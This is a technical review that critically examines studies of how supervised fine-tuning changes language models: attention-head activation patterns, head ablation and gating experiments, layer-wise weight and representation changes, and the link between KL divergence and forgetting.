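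Differences in testing are the most likely explanation for the HaluEval score, which rose to 76.0% after one pass in Ren's experiment but fell to nearly zero in Huan's. They may also affect other results, since the two teams' scores for the base model before fine-tuning differ by 8 points on LiveCodeBench and 17 on MATH500. Ren's team allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, while Huan's description of the tests doesn't give a limit. After one pass, Ren's model used nearly 19,000 tokens per programming problem, so a tighter limit would have cut off many of its answers. The two sets of problems also differed in source and difficulty, and neither study tested whether that matters.

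The gap between the two RL runs, 55.7% and 19.7% on AIME, is also unexplained. Ren and colleagues mention that GRPO is sensitive to reward design and can stop exploring too early, but they don't show that either problem affected their run. Both teams have released their fine-tuned models. Running Huan's SFT model through Ren's tests would show how much of its loss in programming comes from the training rather than the measurement.

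## What do attention heads show about fast learning?

Benchmark scores can show that fine-tuning on a thousand examples changed a model, but not what changed inside it. To find out, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads in *Analyzing the Rapid Generalization of SFT*, the final version of the 2024 paper that treats heads as the network's basic functional units. They propose that pretraining gives a model heads for many basic skills, and that SFT works quickly because it only has to bring the right heads into use for each task.

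Their measurements change early in training and differ between tasks, but they depend on the loss, which falls during training whatever the heads do. The team also never switched a head off to see whether it mattered. Later studies switched heads off and found some that a model needs. The evidence that fine-tuning gave those heads their role is much weaker.

### One number per head

The proportions in which a head blends in information from earlier tokens form a table called the attention matrix, $\Gamma$. Zhao and colleagues define the *activation level* of head $h$ in layer $l$ as

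$$AL_{l,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Gamma_{l,h}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial \Gamma_{l,h}},$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ examples of a task and $L(x_i)$ is the model's loss on it. The fraction on the right is a gradient. It gives the rate at which the loss would change if an entry in the attention matrix grew slightly. The natural way to get a single number from the product is to multiply each entry by its own gradient and add up the results.

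Suppose a token draws 0.7 of its information from one earlier token and 0.3 from another, and the corresponding gradients are 0.2 and −0.4. The products are 0.14 and −0.12, which add up to an activation level of 0.02. This means that if the whole head became 1% stronger, the loss would rise by about 0.0002.

In this example, both entries matter a fair amount, but their effects nearly cancel. Without the minus sign, the total would be 0.26. The published formula keeps the signs, but Zhao and colleagues describe the measure as using absolute values, and their later statistics only make sense for non-negative numbers. They presumably dropped the signs at some step, and which heads look important depends on which step it was.

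The *activation pattern* for a task is the table of these numbers, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Llama3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its pattern has 1,024 entries. The team computed patterns for Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OPT-6.7B before and after full fine-tuning. Their seven tasks were GSM8K, MATH, ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Code Search Net (a coding dataset) and SGSM, which contains school mathematics problems with solutions in Python.

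### How evenly the heads contribute

To summarise a pattern, Zhao and colleagues used three statistics. For $n$ heads with activation levels $a_1, \dots, a_n$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they are

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |a_i - a_j|}{2n\sum_i a_i}, \qquad \text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{n\sum_i (a_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\sum_i (a_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

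The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all heads have the same level and approaches 1 when one head among many accounts for the entire total. For four heads at (4, 0, 0, 0), it is 0.75. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the typical spread relative to the average. Kurtosis is sensitive to extreme values because it raises each deviation to the fourth power. It equals 3 for a bell curve, and a few heads far above the rest can raise it into the hundreds.

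| Model | Gini, before and after SFT | CV, before and after | Kurtosis, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.50 → 0.33 | 1.19 → 0.71 | 95.4 → 39.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 → 0.38 | 1.71 → 1.23 | 241.0 → 130.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.42 → 0.38 | 1.06 → 0.82 | 50.7 → 24.2 |

All nine values fell, so the patterns became more even. Kurtosis stayed far above 3, which means a few heads still stood out. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SFT raises the activation levels of heads that the task needs.

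These statistics can't show that activation levels rose. If every level doubled or halved, all three statistics would stay the same, because each one divides out the overall scale. A pattern can also become more even because its strongest heads weaken. If four heads go from (8, 2, 1, 1) to (4, 2, 1, 1), the Gini coefficient falls from 0.46 to 0.31, although no head has become more active. The average activation level before and after training would distinguish this case from one in which the weaker heads become more active.

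### More even, yet selective?

The team also describes SFT as activating heads selectively, which seems to clash with a more even activation pattern, because activating only a few heads for each task should raise the Gini coefficient.

They argue for selectivity by correlating the changes in activation patterns across tasks. After SFT, the tasks fell into two groups, with mathematics and code in one and text reasoning in the other. The patterns of different tasks also became less alike.

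Both findings can be true if training on each task raises the levels of different heads. Suppose that before training, four heads have levels (10, 1, 1, 1) on both mathematics and code. Training on mathematics changes the mathematics levels to (10, 6, 1, 1), and training on code changes the code levels to (10, 1, 6, 1). The Gini coefficient falls from 0.52 to 0.44 for each task, and the correlation between the two tasks' levels falls from 1 to 0.56. "Selective" would then mean that tasks use different heads in addition to a few that they all use.

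Noise can also lower the correlations. If the estimates for each head become less reliable after training, two tasks will look less alike even if they use the same heads. Researchers can check for this by computing a task's pattern separately on each half of its examples and measuring how well the two patterns agree.

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ran this check on a different measure of importance, the rise in loss when a head's output is replaced by its average. To find the heads that matter for mathematical reasoning in particular, he subtracted each head's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning. The resulting ranking differed from the plain ranking by importance, but no more than it differed from itself when he recomputed it on other examples, so most of the apparent specialisation was indistinguishable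 from noise. The two studies used different models and methods, but a similar check would show how much of the task-specificity in Zhao's patterns is real.

### What a falling loss does to the numbers

SFT reduces the loss, which usually makes gradients smaller too. If a model gives the correct token probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's final score for that token is $p - 1$. In the "7 + 5" example, training raised the probability of "12" from 0.5 to 0.9, so the size of this gradient fell from 0.5 to 0.1, and gradients earlier in the network shrank with it. On this token, activation levels would drop to roughly a fifth of their old values even if every head worked as before.

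The drop can change the Gini coefficient and the correlations because it isn't uniform: SFT makes some tokens predictable much faster than others. A base model often assigns low probability to the expected answer format, so format tokens have large gradients at first, and the heads that affect them dominate the pattern. Once the model has learned the format, those tokens contribute little, and the heads that process the task's content account for more of the pattern. The pattern could therefore become more even and more specific to the task without any change in how the model handles the content. Computing the pattern separately for format tokens and content tokens would test this explanation.

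Mishra's results show that importance scores can be very unreliable when the loss is nearly zero. He measured head importance in four models that write out their reasoning, using only the final-answer tokens. The reasoning had already stated the answer, so the average loss on those tokens was between 0.0001 and 0.004. In the two models that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, a single head accounted for at least 97% of the total importance. The ranking of heads correlated only weakly (0.12 to 0.35) with the ranking based on the reasoning tokens.

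Mishra removed about 12% of the heads from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, starting with those ranked least important. When the ranking was based on the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens, GSM8K accuracy was 28 points lower in one model and 32 points lower in the other. At 7 billion parameters, the results varied too much to tell whether the choice of tokens mattered.

Zhao and colleagues averaged over whole answers, so their loss was probably never as close to zero as in Mishra's experiment. The low loss in Mishra's experiment also made importance more concentrated, whereas SFT made Zhao's patterns more even. A falling loss can therefore change these statistics a lot, but not in one predictable direction.

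### Building a complex task from simpler ones

The most striking result in Zhao's study concerns tasks that combine skills. Solving a school mathematics problem with a Python program takes both arithmetic reasoning and programming. If heads are the units of skill, the change in activation pattern for the combined task should be close to a weighted sum of the changes for its parts:

$$\Delta AP^{\text{complex}} = \sum_{i}\alpha_i\,\Delta AP^{\text{basic}_i} + \varepsilon.$$

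Here $\Delta AP$ is the change in a task's pattern during fine-tuning, $\alpha_i$ is the weight of basic task $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between $\Delta AP$ and the weighted sum. The team chose the weights by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors.

A model with four heads shows how this works:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for mathematics | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
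| Change for code | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 × mathematics + 1 × code | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Change for mathematics solved in code | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

With weights of 0.5 and 1, the sum matches the combined task exactly, so $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, is 1. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between heads that the sum accounts for.

For SGSM, the best fit came from GSM8K and Code Search Net, with an $R^2$ of 0.97. The team also tried Infinity Instruct, a large collection whose examples are labeled with the skills they require. They predicted the pattern for examples that need both logical reasoning and programming from the patterns for examples that need only one skill, with an $R^2$ of 0.95.

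A change shared across tasks can explain such results, but overfitting can't, because two weights can't match a thousand or so numbers by luck. Suppose fine-tuning on almost anything changes four heads by about (10, 6, 2, 0), perhaps because the model is learning to answer in the expected form. The combined task changes them slightly differently, by (10, 7, 1, 0), and cookery questions change them by (11, 6, 2, 1). Multiplying the cookery changes by 0.95 then predicts the combined task with an $R^2$ of 0.95, although cookery has nothing to do with mathematics or code.

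A few heads with very large changes make this more likely, because $R^2$ is based on squared differences and those heads can determine most of its value. If the changes are as unevenly spread across heads as the patterns themselves, a high $R^2$ may show little more than that two tasks affect the same few heads.

For this reason, the ranking of the basic tasks is better evidence than 0.97 on its own. Mathematics and code came first, as the theory predicts. But SGSM's problems are very similar to GSM8K's, so comparing the texts might have picked the same task. A stricter test would subtract the average change across all tasks before fitting, then check whether mathematics and code still explain the combined task better than other pairs do.

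### The first few steps

To follow patterns during training, Zhao and colleagues compared each checkpoint's pattern with the base model's on the same task. They measured the correlation between the two patterns and the mean squared error, the average squared difference between matching heads. Both measures changed quickly in the first steps and more slowly afterwards.

Their main explanation for fast learning is that the pattern of heads changes early, so a small dataset can be enough. The timing fits He, Ding and colleagues' experiments, in which the held-out loss reached its minimum within 800 examples. But the training loss usually falls fastest at the start, so gradients also shrink most quickly then. That alone would make the mean squared error rise early. The correlation is more informative because a uniform drop in activation levels leaves it unchanged.

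The changes also depended on the base model. OPT-6.7B, the oldest and weakest of the three, changed most, especially on MATH. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its original pattern was poorly suited to such problems, and that weaker models need more examples because they have less prior knowledge. This is consistent with other evidence that small datasets work best on capable base models. But the comparison includes only three models, and they differ in much more than prior knowledge.

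The paper's abstract also attributes the changes to "a few parameters", but the experiment doesn't test this. The team fine-tuned all the weights with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so each weight probably changed only slightly, which is different from changing only a few weights.

### Choosing preparatory data

If a complex task is a weighted sum of simpler ones, the weights in that sum could guide the choice of training data. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 358 Chinese school mathematics questions from MathBench, with 100 for training and 258 for testing. They chose Llama models because these had seen little Chinese.

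They fitted the pattern change for MathBench with a range of basic tasks and kept the two with the largest weights. These were GSM8K, which supplies mathematics in English, and RefGPT, a collection of factual dialogues in Chinese. The number of preparatory examples from task $i$ is then

$$N \times \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j},$$

where $N$ is the total. With weights of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, a set of 1,000 would have 750 examples from one task and 250 from the other. The model trains on this mixture first and on the 100 MathBench questions afterwards. The table gives correct answers out of 258. The random-mix column is an average of five runs.

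| Model | No training | MathBench only | Random mix, then MathBench | Calculated mix, then MathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 74 | 82 | 87 | 95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75 | 94 | 89 | 105 |
| Llama 3 8B | 130 | 135 | 132 | 142 |

The calculated mixture did best with all three models. For Llama 3, the paper reports 55.03% with the mixture and 52.33% with MathBench alone, a difference of seven questions. By the standard-error formula, two separate scores on a test of this size have to differ by about 22 questions before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of the leads is that large. Three results in the same direction are more convincing than one, but they aren't fully independent because the models belong to the same family and answered the same questions.

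The random mix is a useful control because it also gives the model preparatory training. But it uses the same two datasets and varies only their proportions, so it tests whether the weights give a good ratio, not whether activation patterns are a good way to find the datasets. Even without computing gradients, most people would pick mathematics problems and Chinese text to prepare a model for a Chinese mathematics test.

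### Choosing similar questions

The team's other application uses public examples to approximate training on data that a developer can't get, such as a hospital's private records. Zhao and colleagues simulated this with MMLU by treating one subject as private and keeping only a small sample of its questions. After fine-tuning on that sample, they computed its activation pattern and ranked questions from the other subjects by how closely their patterns correlated with it. Then they trained on the top 100, 300 or 500 and compared the results with training on the same number of random questions from outside the subject.

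The table gives average accuracy across mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with the selected questions first and the random ones second:

| Model | No training | 100 questions | 300 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 30.0 | 31.7 / 30.3 | 36.2 / 32.8 | 39.1 / 34.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.1 | 39.1 / 37.1 | 40.5 / 37.6 | 40.7 / 38.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.8 | 57.4 / 56.2 | 58.0 / 56.4 | 57.5 / 56.2 |

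Selection gave the higher score in all nine comparisons. These subjects have about 2,300 test questions, so two separate scores have to differ by about three points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The difference for Llama 7B exceeds that with 300 and 500 training questions. For Llama 3, training on selected questions raised the untrained model's score by about a point at most.

All the training questions were in MMLU's multiple-choice format, which probably accounts for part of the gain over the untrained models, especially for Llama 7B, the oldest. Even training on random questions raised its score by nearly five points. The difference between selected and random questions is better evidence for the selection method, because both sets teach the format. The experiment lacks a comparison with a simpler selection method, such as matching the wording of the questions.

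*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing data but did not test activation patterns. The most similar method it tested was LESS, which also uses gradients. LESS estimates how each candidate example would change the model's weights and selects those that would move the weights in a direction that helps with the target task. The other methods compared the base model's hidden states or the output of a separate text encoder.

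Researchers sorted a large pool of instructions into ten groups, from most to least similar to a target task, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. Greater similarity reliably predicted a lower loss on the target task only when LESS was used to measure it. Lower loss didn't always mean better answers. In the most similar group, examples chosen with the text encoder gave a higher task score than those chosen with LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. Random selection often did as well as the popular methods once the training set reached several thousand examples, and in some settings even the best methods failed to beat the model before fine-tuning.

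This supports the idea that gradients contain information about which examples will help. It also suggests that the advantage in Zhao's experiment, which used at most 500 questions, may shrink with more data.

In *Probing and Boosting Large Language Models Capabilities via Attention Heads*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used attention heads to choose training data without gradients. They trained simple classifiers to find the heads that best predict which of five capabilities, such as mathematical or commonsense reasoning, an example requires. They then broke complex tasks into these capabilities and selected training data to match. This beat LESS by 1 to 1.5 points on MMLU and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, so information from heads can improve selection at least slightly. But a classifier can succeed because a head's output reflects the topic, so this doesn't show that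 the model uses those heads to solve the task.

### Switching heads off

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how individual activation levels affect performance. Gradients describe the effect of a very small change to a head. Removing the head altogether, which researchers call *ablation*, may have quite a different effect, because the rest of the network may compensate or may fail in a way the gradient didn't indicate.

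Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used ablation on models trained to reason at length. They traced which heads belonged to each model's circuit on competition mathematics problems, and called a head *emergent* if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's. In one experiment, they set the output of five to ten heads to zero in two models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen models on a stronger model's reasoning.

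| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | none | 30.0 | 66.2 | 18.6 |
| | emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 17.1 |
| | heads found only in the original model | 30.0 | 53.0 | 12.1 |
| | heads used for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | none | 40.0 | 81.9 | 35.3 |
| | emergent reasoning heads | 53.3 | 78.3 | 35.8 |
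| | heads found only in the original model | 53.3 | 83.1 | 37.3 |
| | heads used for trivia questions | 50.0 | 79.5 | 34.3 |

Park and colleagues see the drops in the smaller model as evidence that the emergent heads matter for reasoning. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0% to 26.6% amounts to one problem. Removing heads that had supposedly dropped out of use lowered the AMC and GPQA scores more than removing the emergent heads did, and removing the trivia heads left the model unable to answer anything. In the larger model, the AIME score rose whichever heads they removed. These results give no sign that reasoning needs some heads more than others.

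Park and colleagues also ran SFT themselves on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and traced its heads every 100 steps. About half of the emergent heads appeared by step 100, and most remained until the end. This early appearance agrees with Zhao's finding, reached by a different method, that patterns change quickly. Reinforcement learning brought in fewer heads, which came and went as the reward changed. However, SFT introduced more new mathematical errors than it fixed, because the model often replaced short solutions with long, roundabout ones.

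Switching off a handful of these SFT heads cut accuracy from 56.0% to 0.1% on MATH and from 13.3% to zero on AIME. But the baseline scores in this comparison are those of the model before SFT. If the team switched off the heads in that model, as the scores suggest, the model already relied on them before SFT, which was supposed to have brought them into use. SFT may have changed how strongly the tracing method picked them out.

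The result also depends on how researchers switch a head off. Setting its output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including a constant part that the rest of the network may depend on for any task. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant part and removes only what varies with the input. When Park and colleagues tried a version of the averaging method on the smaller DeepSeek model, they no longer found a difference between switching off five reasoning heads and switching off five of the original model's heads. Both lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50.

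Removing a single head can still have a large effect. In a preliminary test, Mishra removed the most important head from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6%. Removing each of three randomly chosen heads made little difference. In the 7-billion-parameter version, however, removing one of the three random heads also lowered accuracy by 45 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from these numbers, partly because the model may have lost the ability to write coherent text, which would ruin its score on any test.

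Larger models seem able to lose far more heads. The main example is *Thought Anchors* (2025), which removed *receiver heads* from a reasoning model with 1,920 heads in total. Receiver heads concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences of the reasoning. Removing 128 of them made no significant difference, and removing 256 caused only a small drop in accuracy. Removing 512 left accuracy at 28%, compared with 37% after removing the same number of other heads. Receiver heads do seem to matter more than average, but the difference only appears after the model has lost over a quarter of its heads.

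### Heads in combination

An activation pattern gives each head one number, which treats the head's contribution as independent of what the other heads are doing. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They attached an adjustable gate to every head, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), without changing the models' weights. Then they tuned all the gates together to make the correct answers as likely as possible.

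A gate can end up near 1 only because closing it makes no difference. To rule this out, the team tuned the gates twice, once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. Heads whose gates stayed open both times helped with the task, heads whose gates stayed closed both times interfered with it, and heads whose gates changed with the pressure were irrelevant. Removing heads in order of these scores changed the probability of the correct answers as expected.

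On average, 53% of heads helped with mathematics, compared with 27% for commonsense questions and 26% for syntax. Mathematics seems to depend on many heads at once, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few play a significant role. But activation levels measure the size of an effect, and many heads could each be necessary while contributing little.

A head's role also depended on the random starting point of the tuning. When Nam and colleagues repeated the tuning from ten starting points, 84% of heads helped or interfered at least once, but few had the same role every time. In most of the models, fewer than 5% of heads always helped with commonsense questions. For mathematics, the share was between 18% and 38%. The models apparently contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each perform the same task, so whether a head matters depends on which other heads are active.

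Llama 3.2 3B and its instruction-tuned version had nearly the same overall distribution of helpful, interfering and irrelevant heads, as did the other models. Zhao's patterns, in contrast, became noticeably more even after SFT. The two Llama models allow only a rough comparison before and after instruction tuning, because Meta's tuning involved much more than a small dataset, and similar distributions don't mean that the same heads kept the same roles. The two models also differed greatly in mathematics, where the share of heads that interfered in at least one run rose from 14% to 47% after tuning.

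Another experiment supports the idea that selecting heads can be enough to make a model perform a task. In *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) switched off chosen heads while a model was running. With the right selection, the model performed a particular task without any instruction or change to its weights. They report that suppressing heads outside the chosen group could also improve performance. This makes Zhao's proposal more plausible, because a training method that only changed which heads were active could have large effects. The experiment doesn't show whether SFT works this way. Testing that would require ranking heads by activation level and removing the top ones from the same model before and after fine-tuning.

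## Where in the network does fine-tuning act?

Fine-tuning changes the layers near the output most, but several studies suggest that changes in the middle layers matter more. Most of their evidence is correlational, and the few experiments that swapped or trained particular layers are hard to interpret. Researchers measure the changes in three ways, which can give very different impressions of the same model.

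### Size of the weight change

The simplest measure compares a layer's weights before and after training. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, who are a different team from the one that proposed activation patterns, define it for layer $l$ as

$$\Delta W^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \|W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}\|_F^2}.$$

The formula squares every entry of the difference for each of the four weight matrices in the layer's attention heads, then adds up all the squares. It leaves out the feed-forward network that follows the heads, which usually has more weights than they do.

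The effect of a weight change depends on the input that the weight multiplies, as well as on the size of the change. Suppose part of a layer computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is nearly always zero and $x_2$ is usually about 50. Raising $w_1$ by 3 changes the output very little, while raising $w_2$ by 0.1 usually adds about 5, even though the change to $w_1$ is thirty times larger.

### Similarity of hidden states

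The second kind of measure runs the same texts through both models and compares the hidden states. Cosine similarity does this one text at a time. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between texts. For each model, it builds a table $K$ of how similar every text's hidden state is to every other text's, after subtracting the average hidden state. It then measures how well the two tables agree:

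$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(K_{\text{before}}K_{\text{after}})}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(K_{\text{before}}^2)\,\text{tr}(K_{\text{after}}^2)}}.$$

Here tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. If training rotated all the hidden states by the same 90 degrees, the cosine would fall to 0 but CKA would stay at 1, because the texts would keep their positions relative to one another.

Both measures can miss small but important changes, because the largest numbers dominate them. If a hidden state goes from (100, 1) to (100, −1), the cosine is 0.9998, even though the second number has changed sign and later layers may depend on that sign.

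*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found such a discrepancy in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that was already instruction-tuned. Chopra trained copies of the model on 2,000 examples of a task and compared their hidden states with the original's, both directly and after converting them into features. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, did the conversion by rewriting each hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. In layer 22 of 26, training on GSM8K left the hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.968 to the original's, but the similarity of the features was only 0.708. After training on a test of whether one sentence implies another, the figures were 0.960 and 0.557. The lower figures may exaggerate the change, since a feature switches on only above a threshold and a tiny shift can push it across. Still, a cosine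 similarity of 0.96 is clearly not enough to conclude that little has changed.

Similarity is also a poor guide to where training acted. Even if training altered only layer 10, the change would carry forward, so the hidden states in every later layer could differ from the original.

### Drift and KL divergence

The third kind of measure asks how far the model as a whole has moved. Huan and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which each layer's hidden states vary most. They record the average position $z_i$ along these directions in each of the $L$ layers and compute

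$$d = \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(z_i^{\text{after}} - z_i^{\text{before}}\right)\right\|.$$

This measure averages over layers before computing the distance, so a shift of 10 in one layer cancels a shift of −10 in another. It also ignores all but two directions. Its scale depends on how large a model's hidden states are, so drift figures for different base models aren't comparable.

KL divergence skips the inside of the network and compares the probabilities that two models give to possible outputs $y$:

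$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Suppose a base model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51 with the base model as $P$ and 0.37 with the fine-tuned model as $P$. Neither value depends on which answer is right, but accuracy rises from 50% to 90% if fine-tuning made the right answer more likely and falls to 10% if it made the wrong one more likely.

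KL divergence does limit how much a score can change. *TMS* (2026) proves that the expected score on a task can change, in either direction, by at most the average of $\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$ over its prompts, with the fine-tuned model as $P$. In the example, the limit is 86 points and the actual change is 40. Once the divergence reaches 0.5, the limit is 100 points, which is the largest change possible. Longer answers easily reach that divergence because it adds up over their tokens.

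KL divergence predicts lost abilities better than the other measures. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared them in *RL's Razor* by training a small image network to tell odd digits from even ones and tracking how much it forgot about recognising clothes. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in activations explained 52% to 55%, and changes in weights 34% to 58%.

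They also tested the link by changing the training labels. Among all the fully correct labelings, they calculated the one closest to the base network's own predictions and used it for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of training targets affects forgetting, at least in a small network.

The relation between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across several models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. In that study, some models with a larger divergence forgot less than models with a smaller one.

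### The layers at 0.6 of the depth

Harada and colleagues used their large collection of fine-tuned models to look for layers whose weight changes are associated with better scores. They expressed each layer's position as a fraction of the network's depth, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. At each depth, they calculated the correlation across models between the size of the weight change and the average gain in accuracy.

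Harada and colleagues found that weights changed more in layers closer to the output, but that these changes correlated most strongly with accuracy at a depth of about 0.6, or around layer 19 in a 32-layer network. Weight changes were also most similar across base models in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that models share a mechanism for following instructions there, and that developers might train only those layers.

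A third result points to the same depth. The team took the hidden state at the last token of about 10,000 training prompts and estimated its *intrinsic dimensionality*, the number of independent directions in which nearby points vary. Points on a sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimensionality of 2, even if the sheet is curled up in three-dimensional space. Fine-tuning barely changed this number in the first half of the network. From about 0.6 of the network's depth onwards, the number was higher than in the base model for every model except Yi1.5-9B. The hidden states also formed fewer clusters. The team interprets this to mean that fine-tuned models make fewer broad distinctions between prompts and more fine ones.

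That interpretation is plausible, but the dimensionality result doesn't show that the added directions improve answers. The positive correlation between gains and weight change is also a little surprising, because if the team's low-perplexity datasets worked best by leaving less for training to change, the runs with the largest gains should have changed the weights less. Neither finding explains the other, but both can be true if familiar text changes the weights in a more useful or more consistent way.

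### OLMo 2 and Mistral

Zhao and colleagues compared base models with the fine-tuned versions released by the models' developers. They chose Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, because these have versions trained with SFT and no later reinforcement learning.

In the largest OLMo 2, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The distance between the two models' average hidden states was below 1 for most of the network but exceeded 12 near the end. The team also did its own fine-tuning to track changes in the weights. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the weight change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last one.

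These results agree with Harada's finding that weights change most near the output. The jump in distance is weaker evidence because hidden states grow much larger in the last fifth of the network in both the base and the fine-tuned models. A distance of 12 between large hidden states may be a smaller relative change than a distance of 1 between small ones.

To find out which layers affect performance, Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base model and the fine-tuned one. In one case with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. The team attributes this pattern to new knowledge being stored in the middle layers without overwriting existing knowledge.

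The differences are too small to support that. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so a difference of 0.003 is about 42 questions, and the standard error of a single score near 50% is 0.004. Even a reliable difference would be ambiguous. A model may work just as well with the other version's middle layers because fine-tuning did nothing important there. A better test would use a benchmark on which the base and fine-tuned models score very differently, so that exchanging layers could transfer or remove a large effect.

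### Training only the middle layers

Zhao and colleagues also divided the layers into fifths and trained LoRA on selected fifths, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly the same each time. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent, with the fifths numbered starting from the input.

| OLMo 2 model | LoRA on all layers | Best middle setting | LoRA on one end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 19 | – | 13.5 (last fifth) |
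| 7 billion | 28 | 37.5 (second fifth) | – |
| 13 billion | 27 | 30 (second to fourth) | 22 (first fifth) |
| 32 billion | 29 | 32 (second and third) | 25 (first fifth) |

The 9.5-point lead on the 7-billion-parameter model is too large to be chance if the team used the whole GSM8K test. The three-point leads on the larger models could be chance, because two separate scores at this level need to differ by about 3.5 points to rule out chance. The middle settings in the table are also the best of several the team tried, which favours them over the single all-layer setting.

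The low absolute scores are a bigger problem. The 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one, and its 29% with ordinary LoRA is barely above the 25.8% that Yu and colleagues measured for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model without further training or worked examples. The fine-tuned models should therefore be compared with the base OLMo 2 model given a few worked examples in its prompt. If the base model scores above 37.5% that way, which seems likely for a recent model of this size, every setting in the experiment left the 7-billion-parameter model worse than its base version with a good prompt. Training the middle layers would then have done the least damage, rather than taught the most mathematics.

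The learning rate could explain part of this result, since a rate that is too high for LoRA on all layers may do less harm when only a fifth of them are trained. It can't explain all of it, because training only the first or last fifth did worse than training every layer. Tuning the rate separately for each setting would show how much of the advantage remains.

The second fifth covers depths from 0.2 to 0.4, so the most successful setting excludes the layers at 0.6, where Harada's correlation peaked. The two studies agree only loosely, in that both suggest the most relevant layers are not at either end of the network.

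The pattern looks smoother when the network is divided more finely. Zhao and colleagues trained ten versions of the 13-billion-parameter model, each on a different tenth of the network, and tested them on ToxiGen, a collection of subtly hateful and harmless statements. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first tenth to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last. But if the model only has to decide whether a statement is hateful, all ten versions did worse than guessing, which would score about 50%.

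The team also expected middle-layer training to preserve earlier abilities. On the text of IFEval, perplexity was 14.54 after training only the middle layers and 14.70 after training all layers. The middle-layer figure was closer to the base model's, but the two trained models' figures differ by only about 1%.

### Does drift explain lost abilities?

Huan and colleagues used drift to explain why their models trained with SFT on mathematics lost more of their general abilities than the one trained with reinforcement learning (RL). They argue that SFT disrupts the model's internal representations, while RL preserves them. On mathematics prompts, drift was 19.2 for SFT with thinking and 8.5 for RL. On prompts for other reasoning tasks, it was 6.7 and 3.5, respectively.

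The explanation fits the non-reasoning tasks less well, and those are where the SFT models lost the most. The next table lists all six models in the study built on Qwen3-14B-Base, in order of drift. General-Reasoner is a pair of models trained on a broader mix of subjects. Accuracy is the average over the four non-reasoning benchmarks, on which the base model scored 45.7%.

| Model | Drift on non-reasoning tasks | Average accuracy |
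|---|---|---|
| RL on mathematics | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT on mathematics, with thinking | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| General-Reasoner, RL | 64.8 | 45.9 |
| SFT on mathematics, without thinking | 113.7 | 29.0 |
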